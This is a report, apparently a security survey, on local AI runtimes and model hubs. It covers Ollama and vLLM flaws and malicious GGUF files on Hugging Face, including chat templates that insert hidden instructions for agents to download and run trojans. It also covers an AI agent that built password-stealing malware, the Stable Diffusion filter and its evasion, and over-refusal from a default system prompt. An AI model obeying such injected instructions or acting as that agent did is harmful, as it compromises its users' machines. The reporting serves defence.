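Cyera got a fix from Ollama more easily, but had no easier time getting the news to users. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw, listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2026-7482, that an attacker could exploit with three requests and no password. The attacker would first upload a small GGUF file labelled as containing far more data than it did. When Ollama converted the file to another precision, it read past the end and copied whatever was next in memory into the new model. The attacker could then have Ollama upload that model to the attacker's own server. The stolen memory could include other people's prompts and the passwords or API keys that operators had given to Ollama.

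Cyera emailed Ollama on 2 February 2026 and sent a reminder on 13 February. Ollama acknowledged the flaw and shared a fix on 25 February, 23 days after the first email and well within the 90 days that llama.cpp asks for. According to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), the fix shipped the same day in version 0.17.1, but the release notes didn't identify it as a security fix.

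Ollama had asked the researcher to obtain a CVE number without its help. The researcher warned the next day that users wouldn't know the update was urgent. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, had not assigned a number by late April, so Cyera asked another organisation, Echo, for one, and the entry appeared on 1 May. For 65 days, anyone who studied Ollama's public code could have worked out the attack, while most users had no particular reason to update.

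By contrast, CERT/CC, a US government-sponsored centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, reported that it was "unable to reach the vendor" about a flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-5757, which Jeremy Brown had found with help from AI. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February and published *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (VU#518910) on 22 April 2026, reporting that no patch was available.

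The two are very probably the same flaw. Both arise when Ollama converts a GGUF file and depend on a false count of the numbers in that file, and in both the attacker gets the stolen memory out by uploading the new model. CERT/CC asks for the claimed count to be checked against the real size of the data, and Cyera says Ollama's patch does this. The official catalogue entry, CERT/CC's *There exists an unauthenticated remote information disclosure vulnerability* (2026), lists only version 0.13.5, which predates the fix, as affected. But CERT/CC says an attacker could also write to memory, whereas Cyera describes only reading it.

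Nobody involved appears to have confirmed the match. In September, CERT/CC still said there was no patch. The tracker entry for the Fedora operating system, *CVE-2026-5757 ollama* (Sharma, 2026), listed no fixed version in August. An administrator who reads these records could conclude that updating won't help, when it almost certainly will. Ollama could settle the question with a short statement.

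Ollama was corresponding with Cyera in the same month that CERT/CC failed to reach it, so the company doesn't seem to ignore all reports. But others have also had trouble getting a reply. Debian's *CVE-2026-5530* page records that Ollama "did not respond in any way" to a report of a different flaw. In January, the security firm Striga reported that Ollama's Windows updater didn't check whether an update was genuine. NewMaxx writes that Ollama acknowledged the report and then stopped answering. Striga and Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, disclosed the flaw publicly on 29 April, and *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) dates the fix to 11 May. Publicity seems to have worked better than private email in this case.

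### Servers without a password

The memory leak was so serious partly because Ollama doesn't require a password. llama-server doesn't either, unless the operator sets one. Sen and colleagues found that many parts of all four runtimes they studied have authentication turned off by default, and that users often leave it off. They attribute 14 of the 60 flaws in their study to weak access control. The developers designed these programs for one person on one machine, but people then put them on networks.

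Cyera, which sells data-security products and so has some interest in exaggerating the danger, estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet. According to GitLab's security database, Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine unless the operator changes a setting, which many do. Cyera's claim that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default therefore seems to be wrong. If GitLab is right, many of those operators exposed their servers by using a documented option, and Ollama could have required a password whenever someone chose it.

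No runtime treats the missing password as a vulnerability. NewMaxx calls it documented behaviour that operators are responsible for correcting. That is reasonable when a company runs the server and employs someone to secure it, but much less so when the operator is someone who changed one setting to reach a model from another room and didn't realise that strangers might be able to reach it too.

### Too many reports and too few reviewers

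llama.cpp's maintainers describe themselves in the policy as volunteers working "on a reasonable-effort basis". Even before they narrowed it, they were asking other contributors to help review private reports. The wording survived into March 2026, a month after Hugging Face hired the project's core team, so it may now understate what they can do. vLLM's maintainers are short of people as well. When a non-profit offered them a free security audit, in Derek_OSTIF, in *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, a maintainer welcomed it and said the project's greatest need was people to help fix the issues.

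None of the three projects publishes how many AI-generated reports it receives, so it is hard to judge how much these reports add to the workload. llama.cpp's ban on reports written entirely by AI is understandable, but authorship is a poor guide to whether a report is true. Brown used AI to find what looks like the same Ollama flaw that Cyera found, and CERT/CC considered it worth publishing.

Requiring a working proof is a better filter, because a maintainer can run a script to check the claim. It also moves work from the maintainers to the reporter, who has more reason to do it. OpenAI takes on similar work as a reporter under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which has a security engineer review each flaw that the company's automated systems find before it contacts the maintainers. A proof is harder to supply for flaws that depend on timing, like the ones in llama-server,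 where even the researchers succeeded only about once in 100 attempts. A maintainer who ran such a script ten times might see nothing and close a valid report.

Limited capacity is a good reason to reject vague reports and a fair reason to put crashes last, but a poor reason to leave a demonstrated flaw in the core library unfixed for months. This is especially true when someone else has already written the patch, as Cyera did for all five of its unpatched flaws. Sen and colleagues found that fixes for memory errors were usually tiny, often a single check on a number read from a file. Maintainers still have to review and test such a change, but for a program that so many others build on, the work seems small given how many people it protects.

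Telling users about a fix takes even less work. vLLM's team publishes an advisory for each confirmed flaw and refers to it in the release notes. Ollama is a company, so it can't cite a lack of volunteers as an excuse. It could have used one line in the release notes for version 0.17.1 to tell users two months earlier that they needed to update.

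## Malicious model files: what hubs scan and what loaders trust

llama.cpp's maintainers tell users to run untrusted models in a sandbox. Many people probably rely on the hub instead. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and displays the results on its website, but a user who downloads a model through another program may never see them.

| Step | What the software checks | Result | What happens next |
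|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The hub's scanners look for malware and dangerous code | A badge beside the file, and a message on the page if any file looks unsafe | Visitors to the website can see the warning |
| Download | Nothing about safety, in a 2024 test | A copy on the user's disk | The runtime receives the file without the badge |
| Loading | Whether the file's structure is valid and, for Python code, whether the user agreed to run it | The model loads or the program shows an error | The chat program uses whatever loaded |
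| Chat | Usually nothing | The chat template adds its text to the conversation | The model may follow that text as an instruction |

### Why some model files can run code

Model weights are only numbers, but loading them can run malicious code if the file format allows it. For years, most models made with the PyTorch library used pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call any function, including one that runs commands on the computer, so a person can be attacked just by opening the file. Since early 2025, PyTorch has loaded these files in a restricted mode by default, which blocks most such attacks unless the user turns it off.

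Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, to avoid the problem. A safetensors file has a table that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and runs nothing. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) points out that the loader also rejects any file that the listed blocks don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't add a hidden program at the end.

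GGUF doesn't contain Python objects either, but its loaders are less strict. Runtimes such as llama.cpp read the parts of the file that its header lists and ignore the rest, so an attacker can add a program after the model's data without breaking the model. The program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it.

Safetensors protects only the weights, and a repository can contain many other files. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a fake copy of an OpenAI release with a nearly identical model card. The malware was in a Python script that stole data from Windows machines when run, so checking the format of the weights would not have caught it. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number to make the model look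 popular.

### What Hugging Face's scanners look for

Hugging Face scans a repository each time someone saves a change to it. As of July 2026, it runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Cisco supplies this scanning, with detection rules adapted to AI files.

ClamAV mainly recognises known malware, so the hub uses other scanners for code in model files. One lists the functions that a pickle file would call and flags those known to be dangerous. Another, from the security company Protect AI, covers pickle, Keras (a format that can also carry code) and other attacks, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. JFrog, another security company, looks for models that run code as they load and then checks whether that code is malicious. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, has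 also connected its analysis to the hub.

JFrog added the second step because harmless models can contain code too. Its example is a test file named to indicate that it was benign and that any detection would be a false positive. The hub's other scanners marked it unsafe. JFrog sells a competing product, so it had a reason to choose an embarrassing example, but the problem is real. People who keep seeing warnings on harmless files will learn to ignore the warnings.

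The scanners also miss real attacks. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that claimed to hold a language model but contained only a 10-kilobyte pickle file, which gave an attacker control of the computer that opened it. The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner had either reported no issue or not yet finished. A user could easily have mistaken the unfinished scans for a clean result, since the hub shows no badge while a file is waiting or after a scan fails.

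A list of dangerous functions will always be incomplete, and Hugging Face has acknowledged this. Its documentation, as quoted by Protect AI, warns that the pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* reports that the hub's labels miss some malicious models and flag some harmless ones. Because the scan results are public, an attacker can also upload a file, see whether the scanners flag it, and try again.

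File size may leave a larger gap. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the hub's documentation limits malware scanning to files under 2 GB. The July version described scanning every file and gave no limit, so Hugging Face may have changed which files it scans or only the description. At four bits per parameter, a 2 GB file holds about four billion parameters. A single-file copy of gpt-oss-20b is more than six times the limit. If Cornelißen is right, the antivirus scan skips many files people download to run at home.

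### What happens to a flagged file

If the scanners find an unsafe file, Hugging Face puts a warning on the repository's page and advises the owner to remove the file, but the warning does not appear to block the download. The advice makes sense when a developer has uploaded an infected file by accident, but an attacker will ignore it.

In April 2025, Hugging Face's page for *malicious-models-repo* listed six unsafe files, including a GGUF. All six had been there for about a month. The repository's name suggests that somebody was testing the scanners, and Hugging Face has reasons to keep such repositories online. Its own documentation links to an infected file as an example. The unsafe label is therefore only a warning to users, and someone still has to decide whether to take a repository down. Hugging Face does disable repositories when researchers report an attack, sometimes within hours.

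People who download through a program may not get the warning. In 2024, Protect AI loaded flagged models with code instead of through the website and received no warning. It found the same problem with datasets that ClamAV had flagged. Hugging Face may have changed its download tools since then, though its July 2026 documentation mentions only badges and a message. The file doesn't record its scan result, so a runtime can't get the result by opening the file from disk.

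Hugging Face is in a good position to fix this because it runs the scanners and maintains the Transformers library. Transformers could show the website's warning before it loads a flagged model. Asking users to confirm would probably be better than blocking the file, given how often the scanners are wrong. Developers of other download programs could do the same, but they would first have to accept that the hub's scan results are their concern.

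### Who decides whether to run a repository's code

Some models need Python code that Transformers doesn't include, often because their design is new. The model's developer can put this code in the repository, and an `auto_map` entry in the configuration file gives its location. Transformers runs the code only if the user permits it by setting `trust_remote_code=True`, which is part of the recipe for Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

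With this setting, the library's maintainers let the user decide whether to run a repository's code. The maintainers don't review the code, and the hub scans it but doesn't vouch for it. Once the user agrees, the code can do anything the user's account can do, such as reading passwords or deleting files. It is reasonable for the maintainers to leave the decision to users, since they can't inspect every repository, but many users have no good way to make it. They can read the code, if they know Python well enough, or judge by the name of the account. A person who has just seen an error message will often add the setting simply to make the model load.

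The code can also change after the user has read it. Cornelißen advises recording the exact version checked and distributing only that file within the team. This prevents silent changes but doesn't help if the first version was malicious.

Attackers have used the setting. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that JFrog uncovered in November. An account uploaded what looked like a small Llama model, but its files would steal passwords and keys from anyone who loaded it with the setting switched on. An AI agent had built it, and 14 seconds after the upload the agent ran the attack on its own machine and published its own keys. About five hours later the account returned under another name with a model that had no weights, and the hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that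 day. JFrog found no sign of real victims.

### When vLLM ignored a refusal

Refusing permission protects users only if the program enforces the refusal. vLLM has its own version of the setting, but for several months it sometimes ran a repository's code even when the operator had refused permission.

The first of two flaws disclosed in 2026, CVE-2026-22807, affected vLLM from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026) explains that vLLM followed the `auto_map` entries without checking whether the operator had allowed remote code. The code ran while the server was starting, so an attacker only had to get an operator to load their repository. They didn't need a password and didn't have to send the server a request.

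The second flaw, CVE-2026-27893, lasted longer. Two vLLM files that support particular models from the Nemotron and Kimi families hardcoded the permission as `True`, so vLLM ignored the operator's choice when it used either file to load part of a model. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 as affected. Someone who updated to 0.14.0 to fix the first flaw was still exposed to the second.

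An earlier patch, for CVE-2025-66448, had closed a similar hole in the code that reads configuration files. Neither that patch nor the fix in 0.14.0 covered the two model files, because those files load code by a different route. The advisory's remedy is to make both files use the operator's setting and show a clear error if the model needs code that the operator has refused.

This should fix the two files, but contributors regularly add support for new models and could repeat the mistake each time. vLLM's maintainers could guard against that by sending all remote code through a single check, or by testing every new model file with permission refused. Either would be more reliable than expecting reviewers to notice one wrong word.

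vLLM's maintainers treated running code against the operator's wishes as a security flaw and fixed it. If the operator agrees to run code that turns out to be malicious, they consider vLLM to have worked as designed. This division of responsibility is fair when the operator has made a real choice, but less fair when they have pasted a command from the model's own page.

### Code and instructions in chat templates

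A chat template is also a small program, written in Jinja2, a language for assembling text. A GGUF file stores the template alongside the weights, while models in safetensors format usually keep it in a separate file.

Jinja2 can run Python code unless the program using it prevents this. llama-cpp-python, a separate project that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, did not prevent it in versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71. A malicious template in a model file could run commands on the computer once the user began to chat. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) rates this flaw 9.6 out of 10, and version 0.2.72 fixed it. JFrog notes that the same file could not run commands in Ollama, so whether a file is dangerous can depend on which program opens it.

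A template restricted in this way can still add text to the conversation, which is its purpose. An attacker can use it to insert instructions that the model reads but the user never sees. A model that only chats might then give bad advice or suggest a harmful command, while a model controlling an agent with access to the computer might cause the agent to run the command itself.

The company Pillar Security described this attack in July 2025, and later work tested it on 18 models and four inference engines. Pillar Security argues that the attack isn't technically hard to detect, because anyone who reads the template can find the added instruction. But people don't yet treat templates as code that affects security.

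Users can avoid a bad template by supplying their own, which both llama.cpp and Ollama allow. But they have to know which template is correct, and most people download a GGUF file so that they don't have to deal with separate parts. The hub could help by comparing each template with the one from the model's original developer. People who convert models sometimes change a template to fix a mistake, so a difference would be a reason to look more closely, not proof of an attack.

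### The November 2026 scan

Until last month, the public evidence for template attacks on GGUF models came from laboratory tests. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes at the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. Only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, according to *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a report from the Japanese local-model site Local Model Watch. The scan therefore found about one malicious repository for every 45,000 it could usefully examine.

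Two accounts were responsible. The first, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows trojan hidden after the model's data. The trojan gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The models' templates were clean until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with versions containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command. Running the command would extract and start the trojan. The second account, timdedid, published three copies of one small model. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added an instruction for any agent with access to the computer to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so what it did isn't publicly known.

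ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that neither the hub's antivirus nor its pickle scanners raised an alert on the live files. GGUF files contain no pickle data for a pickle scanner to check, and in one of the Mir2k models the attacker had compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for. The loaders raised no errors either, because the files were valid and the runtimes never read the hidden part.

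Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün writes in the article that the 2,428 downloads are not a count of people. Downloading and loading a model also did not infect a computer unless the victim ran the command or had an agent that ran it. The total was 1,502 on the day of the scan and rose by more than half in a day, mostly through the Mir2k models. Nobody has explained the rise, which could include automated downloads. People who downloaded the Mir2k models before 26 November have the trojan but not the template that triggers it. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be very small.

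Local Model Watch found no official confirmation from Hugging Face, but Cornelißen checked the hub's public data on 29 November and found that all five repositories had been disabled. This suggests that Hugging Face took the report seriously.

### What the scan could miss

The files in those 226,310 repositories contain 2.56 petabytes of weights, far too much for one researcher to download quickly, so Düzgün fetched only the beginning and end of each GGUF file and examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. This was enough to find unusual templates and programs appended after the model's data, but it would miss most things hidden in the middle of a file.

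The researcher's own laboratory work shows why that matters, because it includes a way to hide data in blocks of weights that don't affect the model's output. Researchers had already shown in 2021 that malware could be hidden in the least significant digits of a model's weights. A scan that never reads the weights can't find either. It also can't detect a model that someone has trained to misbehave, since such a model contains no suspicious program. Hidden malware still needs something to extract it, so checking the templates might catch some of these attacks indirectly.

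The template check could also miss some attacks. An instruction to download a script is easy to recognise, but one that subtly changes the model's advice could look like an ordinary system prompt. Düzgün then removed research samples and security tests from the results by hand. This was necessary because the hub hosts many of them, but it might have removed real malware too, if an attacker had labelled it as research.

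The scan was narrower than the figure of 3.27 million repositories suggests. The published checks concern GGUF files, and finding malicious pickle files or Python scripts would require different checks. JFrog had found the password-stealing models on the same hub two days earlier. The scan also excluded private repositories.

The result of a scan also depends on when it runs. If Düzgün had looked a day earlier, the Mir2k templates would have looked harmless, and only the extra data at the end would have looked suspicious. The same account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected to be released, such as Qwen4-27B. Its owner could have filled them at any time after the scan.

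Hugging Face could repeat these checks whenever someone changes a file. It already stores the data, so it could read whole files without downloading them. Runtimes could also reject GGUF files with unexplained data at the end, as the safetensors loader does. This check is simple because the header shows where the model's data should end. It would have exposed both Mir2k files even if every hub had missed them, but it would not have caught the timdedid templates, which were part of a valid file.

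The scan covered only one hub. On 29 November, Cornelißen found an identical copy of the timdedid model on Ollama's site, where it had 173 downloads and was still available.

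## Filters, default prompts and watermarks that ship outside the weights

Many safeguards are stored apart from the model's weights, so they are easily lost when another project reuses the model. An image filter is usually a second model with its own download, a default system prompt may be a few lines in a developer's example code, and the program often adds a watermark after the model has finished. If the next project's maintainers leave one out, the model still runs and few users will notice. A malicious chat template in a GGUF file is harder to lose, because it is in the same file as the weights and reaches everyone who copies the model.

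### How the Stable Diffusion checker works

The best-documented example is the safety checker for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. Stability AI announced the model for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released it to the public 12 days later. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) point out that the checker was added to the code only three days before the public release. Nobody had documented how it worked, so they read the code.

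The checker runs after the model has made an image. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The checker comes with the embeddings of 17 sensitive phrases. It compares each new image with all of them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Each phrase *c* has its own threshold, and the checker blocks the image if, for any phrase,

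cos(image, *c*) − threshold(*c*) + *a* > 0

The adjustment *a* is normally 0, but it rises to 0.01 if the image is also close to one of three "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. An image that scores 0.195 for a phrase with a threshold of 0.200 passes if it shows an adult, but the checker should block it if it shows a child. A match with a special care concept doesn't block an image by itself, so ordinary pictures of children get through.

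When the checker finds a match, the program replaces the whole image with black and suggests trying another prompt. Boykis got a black square while trying to make a picture of dolphins (*Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, 2022). According to a comment in the code, developers can raise *a* for a stronger filter, "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images".

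All 17 phrases concern sex or nudity, so the checker does nothing about violence or gore. Developers couldn't easily have known this, because the release contained the embeddings without the phrases. The Stable Diffusion team told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit words. In the model card discussion *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert gives a different explanation, that hiding the concepts makes the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Rando and colleagues still recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly. A user in the model card discussion asked for at least a broad hint of what the checker detected besides nudity. An honest answer would have been that it detected nothing else, and a company building a children's app on the model would have wanted to know that.

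### From a default to a missing part

Most developers encountered the safety checker through Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators. A Diffusers pipeline bundles the models and code needed to generate an image. The first Stable Diffusion pipeline included the checker and ran it by default.

Version 0.5.1 of the library made the safety filter easier to switch off, with a single setting. The person who announced this in *Lesson 9 official topic*, on a fast.ai programming course forum, said the setting was only for experiments and research, and asked people not to use it in "anything facing the public" because they might breach the model's licence. This division of labour is sensible because the maintainers supply a cautious default, and a developer who removes it has to do so deliberately, after a warning. It also fits Hugging Face's *Diffusers’ Ethical Guidelines*,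 in which the project accepts a "collective responsibility" to anticipate and reduce the technology's risks.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022 without the default safety checker in its pipeline. On 24 November a contributor merged a change to the model's repository, *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker* (patrickvonplaten, 2022), which added two lines, removed one and had no description. The change may have been reasonable, since Stability AI had filtered the new model's training data and a warning could have alarmed people needlessly. But the warning was also the easiest way for a developer to find out that the checker was gone.

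A missing checker is easy to overlook when there is no warning. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, one person ran a fine-tuned model and got an image with `nsfw_content_detected=None`. A working checker returns `True` or `False` for each image. `None` meant that the image had not been checked, but a hurried developer could easily read it as "none detected".

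Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the next major version, didn't have a safety checker in Diffusers either. When a developer asked how to attach one, a reply in *SDXL Safety Checker* confirmed that the pipeline had dropped it and gave about 30 lines of code for running the old checker separately. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL*, the documentation for Diffusers 0.38, still lists no checker among the pipeline's parts.

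People who fine-tune models can leave out the checker too. The first version of one fine-tuned model had it and the second didn't. In *Safety Checker*, a user named yekta asked for it back, arguing that anyone who disliked it could turn it off. Yekta was invited to contribute the change and did, though somebody had to rename one of the files. Nobody in the exchange objected to the checker, which had disappeared because including it was a small extra job.

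Some projects further downstream have put the checker back. In May 2024, rickstaa (2024) switched it on by default in a program that serves image models to other applications. Replicate, a company that runs models for its customers, uses a checker on images that people make through its website with the models SDXL and Flux, or fine-tuned versions of either, according to its *Safety checking*. These organisations run the model themselves, and it could damage their reputations if it produced pornography for a stranger.

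The same motive shows in an argument over a Space, a browser demo hosted on Hugging Face. In *Safety checker is way too sensitive*, a visitor named Krebzonide complained that the checker kept blocking harmless images and offered to write a button to disable it. The demo's owner, SimianLuo, refused, having found that the model sometimes produced explicit images without the checker, but said users were free to copy the Space or download the model. Krebzonide had already copied the Space, switched off the checker and confirmed that the blocked images were harmless.

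SimianLuo's position is more coherent than it may look, because an owner can be responsible for what a public demo shows without being responsible for every private copy. But few owners seem to take responsibility even for their public demos. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) found in *Unmoderated by Design* that only 3% of the Spaces they audited checked their outputs, typically with this same checker.

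| Layer | Checker's default | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 in Diffusers | On | Any developer, with one setting |
| Stable Diffusion 2 in Diffusers | Absent | Nobody needed to; a developer could add it |
| SDXL in Diffusers | Absent | Nobody needed to; a developer could run it separately |
| SimianLuo's Space | On | The owner, or a visitor who made a copy |
| Replicate's website | On for SDXL, Flux and their fine-tunes | Replicate |

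### How often the checker is wrong

The checker is fairly good at detecting sexual images, the one thing it was built for. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight image classifiers on about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures. It scored each with F1, which combines the share of unsafe images a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On sexual images the checker scored 0.785, the best of the five conventional classifiers, while the much larger GPT-4V scored 0.847.

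The checker scored lower on AI-generated images (0.727) than on real ones (0.833), and a filter for an image generator checks only AI-generated images. If its two types of error were equally common, a score of 0.727 would mean that it missed about 27% of sexual images and that about 27% of the images it flagged were not sexual. Qu and colleagues found that nudity in an artistic style often got past the checker and two similar classifiers.

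In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured what the checker does for a user of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They gave the model prompts from a standard set that tends to produce inappropriate images and counted the unsafe outputs.

| Type of image | Unsafe without the checker | Unsafe with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 8% |
| Violent | 32% | 28% |
| Shocking | 37% | 31% |
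| Illegal activity | 23% | 22% |
| All categories | 27% | 21% |

The checker removed about two thirds of the sexual images and very little else, as its 17 phrases suggest. A separate nudity test found that it removed 67%, but only 53.5% on the harder of two sets of prompts. Meng and colleagues were promoting a competing safeguard, and they counted unsafe images with automatic classifiers. One classifier, NudeNet, scored only 0.624 in UnsafeBench, so they were judging the checker partly with a less accurate tool. The large drop in sexual images is probably real, but I would not trust the exact percentages.

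False alarms are harder to measure because they depend on what people ask for. Rando and colleagues requested pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". For some reason, CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the stored phrase "NSFW" (not safe for work). *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) avoided the checker as a research tool because of its high false positive rate.

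InvokeAI is a program for making images at home, and its *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker* describes these errors more candidly than the checker's own developers did. It warns that the checker sometimes flags innocent images and frequently misses gore, and it uses the name "NSFW Checker" because "safety checker" promises too much. Users can turn the checker on or off in the settings. It adds about a second per image and needs 1.2 GB of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 GB for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which rules out cards with less than 6 GB. That was a real burden in 2023 for people with cheap hardware, and a better reason for making the checker optional than any of its mistakes.

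### Filtering the training data instead

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses the history of image generators to argue that developers should put their effort elsewhere. It begins with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in April 2022. OpenAI kept the weights private, removed explicit images from the training data, filtered prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got some explicit images from the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make sexual images of particular people.

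Stable Diffusion 1 came out four months later with a licence, a user agreement and the checker, which anyone who downloaded the model could disable. The model's training data contained a substantial amount of pornography. Other developers soon released tools that could train the model to reproduce a person's face from three to five photographs, and then websites appeared that "undress" people in photos. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the checker was not a substantial barrier.

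Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Users complained that the new model was useless for pornography, and some abandoned it. Searches for three explicit terms on Civitai, a hub for image and video models, returned at least 179,345 images made with version 1 and its derivatives, but only 128 for version 2.

That ratio of 1,401 to 1 exaggerates the effect, because version 2 was much less popular for everything. A fairer measure is the number of explicit models per ordinary model on the same site, which was 0.49 for models built on version 1 and 0.20 for those built on version 2. This still suggests that data filtering discouraged people from adapting the model for pornography, though by a factor of about two and a half.

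In Meng and colleagues' tests, version 2.1, which also had filtered training data, produced sexual images for 15% of the prompts, nearly twice as many as version 1.4 with its checker on. So the checker blocked more of what the model produced, but data filtering did more to change what people used the model for. This is probably because people who wanted pornography switched off the checker, whereas they could undo the data filtering only by retraining the model, which takes more work.

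Data filtering can also fail. Alibaba reported using an automatic explicit-content score to filter the training data for its video model Wan 2.1, but the Wan 2 models dominate explicit AI video on the sites that Kamachee and colleagues searched. Alibaba published no details of the filtering, so outsiders can't tell whether it filtered too little or users later trained the models to produce explicit content. Kamachee and colleagues asked the developers of ten popular open video models about their safeguards, and only one replied.

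### Default system prompts

A default system prompt is even easier to lose than a filter, because it is only text. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its reference code added a default system prompt if the developer didn't supply one. This prompt told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content.

Users soon complained that the model was refusing harmless requests. In August, Meta recommended removing the prompt as a default and kept it only as an example, saying that broad instructions to be cautious could cause false refusals. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which had also adopted the prompt, later turned it off by default. Unlike with the image checker, the prompt disappeared because its own developer decided that it did more harm than good.

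Meta had a good case for removing Llama 2's default system prompt, because the model already had refusal training in its weights and the prompt added a second layer of caution. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues tested the model with and without the prompt on safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Without the prompt, Llama 2 refused these questions outright less than half as often. For a model with little refusal training, though, a default prompt may provide most of the protection.

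Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral AI released that September, was such a model. Mistral wrote a short safety prompt for it and reported that, with the prompt, the model declined all 175 harmful requests in a test. The prompt modestly lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general quality scored out of 10. The model got 6.84 with no system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with Llama 2's.

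Mistral offered the prompt through the API for its hosted models, as a setting called `safe_prompt` that was off by default. People who downloaded the weights and ran them in llama.cpp or Ollama had no such setting. They could get the same effect by pasting the text in as a system prompt, but they had to know the text existed.

| Layer | Safety prompt's default | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
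| Meta's reference code for Llama 2 | On in July 2023, off from August | Any developer, by supplying another prompt |
| Transformers | On at first, later off | Any developer, with one setting |
| Mistral's API | Off | The developer, who first had to turn it on |
| Mistral's weights in llama.cpp or Ollama | Absent | The user, who first had to paste it in |

A runtime's maintainers have a strong argument for leaving out default prompts. A system prompt changes every answer, and a developer testing a model needs to know exactly what text it received, so even a good hidden instruction would be a nuisance. The argument doesn't apply to a visible option. Runtimes could show a model developer's recommended prompt beside the box where users write their own, turned off by default.

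A safety prompt is also weaker against a determined user than Mistral's perfect score suggests. The 175 requests tested only whether the model would decline when asked directly. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed that a user can sometimes override a system prompt. A runtime that applies the chat template wrongly can also weaken a safety prompt, even one the user copied carefully.

### Watermarks on images

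A watermark hides a signal in an image's pixels that a detector can read later. It doesn't stop anyone from making the image. Reasons for adding one include helping companies keep AI-generated pictures out of the training data for future models and helping people recognise fakes.

Stable Diffusion's original code added an invisible watermark, but Diffusers left it out. ari-holtzman asked why in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Any reason invisible watermarking isn't included and on by default?* The person who replied wasn't sure whether the team had ever discussed it, promised to pass the question on and suggested opening an issue. The people who rewrote the code for the new library seem to have omitted the watermark without ever deciding against it.

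Diffusers did add a watermark for SDXL. In *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*, a user posted two pictures of a burger and fries, and the watermarked one had visible specks. A Diffusers developer had told this user to take the complaint to Stability AI. A master's student who was making synthetic training images worried that the watermark would add a pattern to the data. The student had also hit an error because the separate watermarking library wasn't installed.

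These complaints are reasonable, and the maintainers partly gave way. Diffusers now adds the watermark by default only if the user has installed that library, and a developer can turn the watermark off with one setting. Someone who installs Diffusers alone gets unmarked images and no error. This solved the student's installation problem, but whether an image has a watermark can now depend on which packages are installed.

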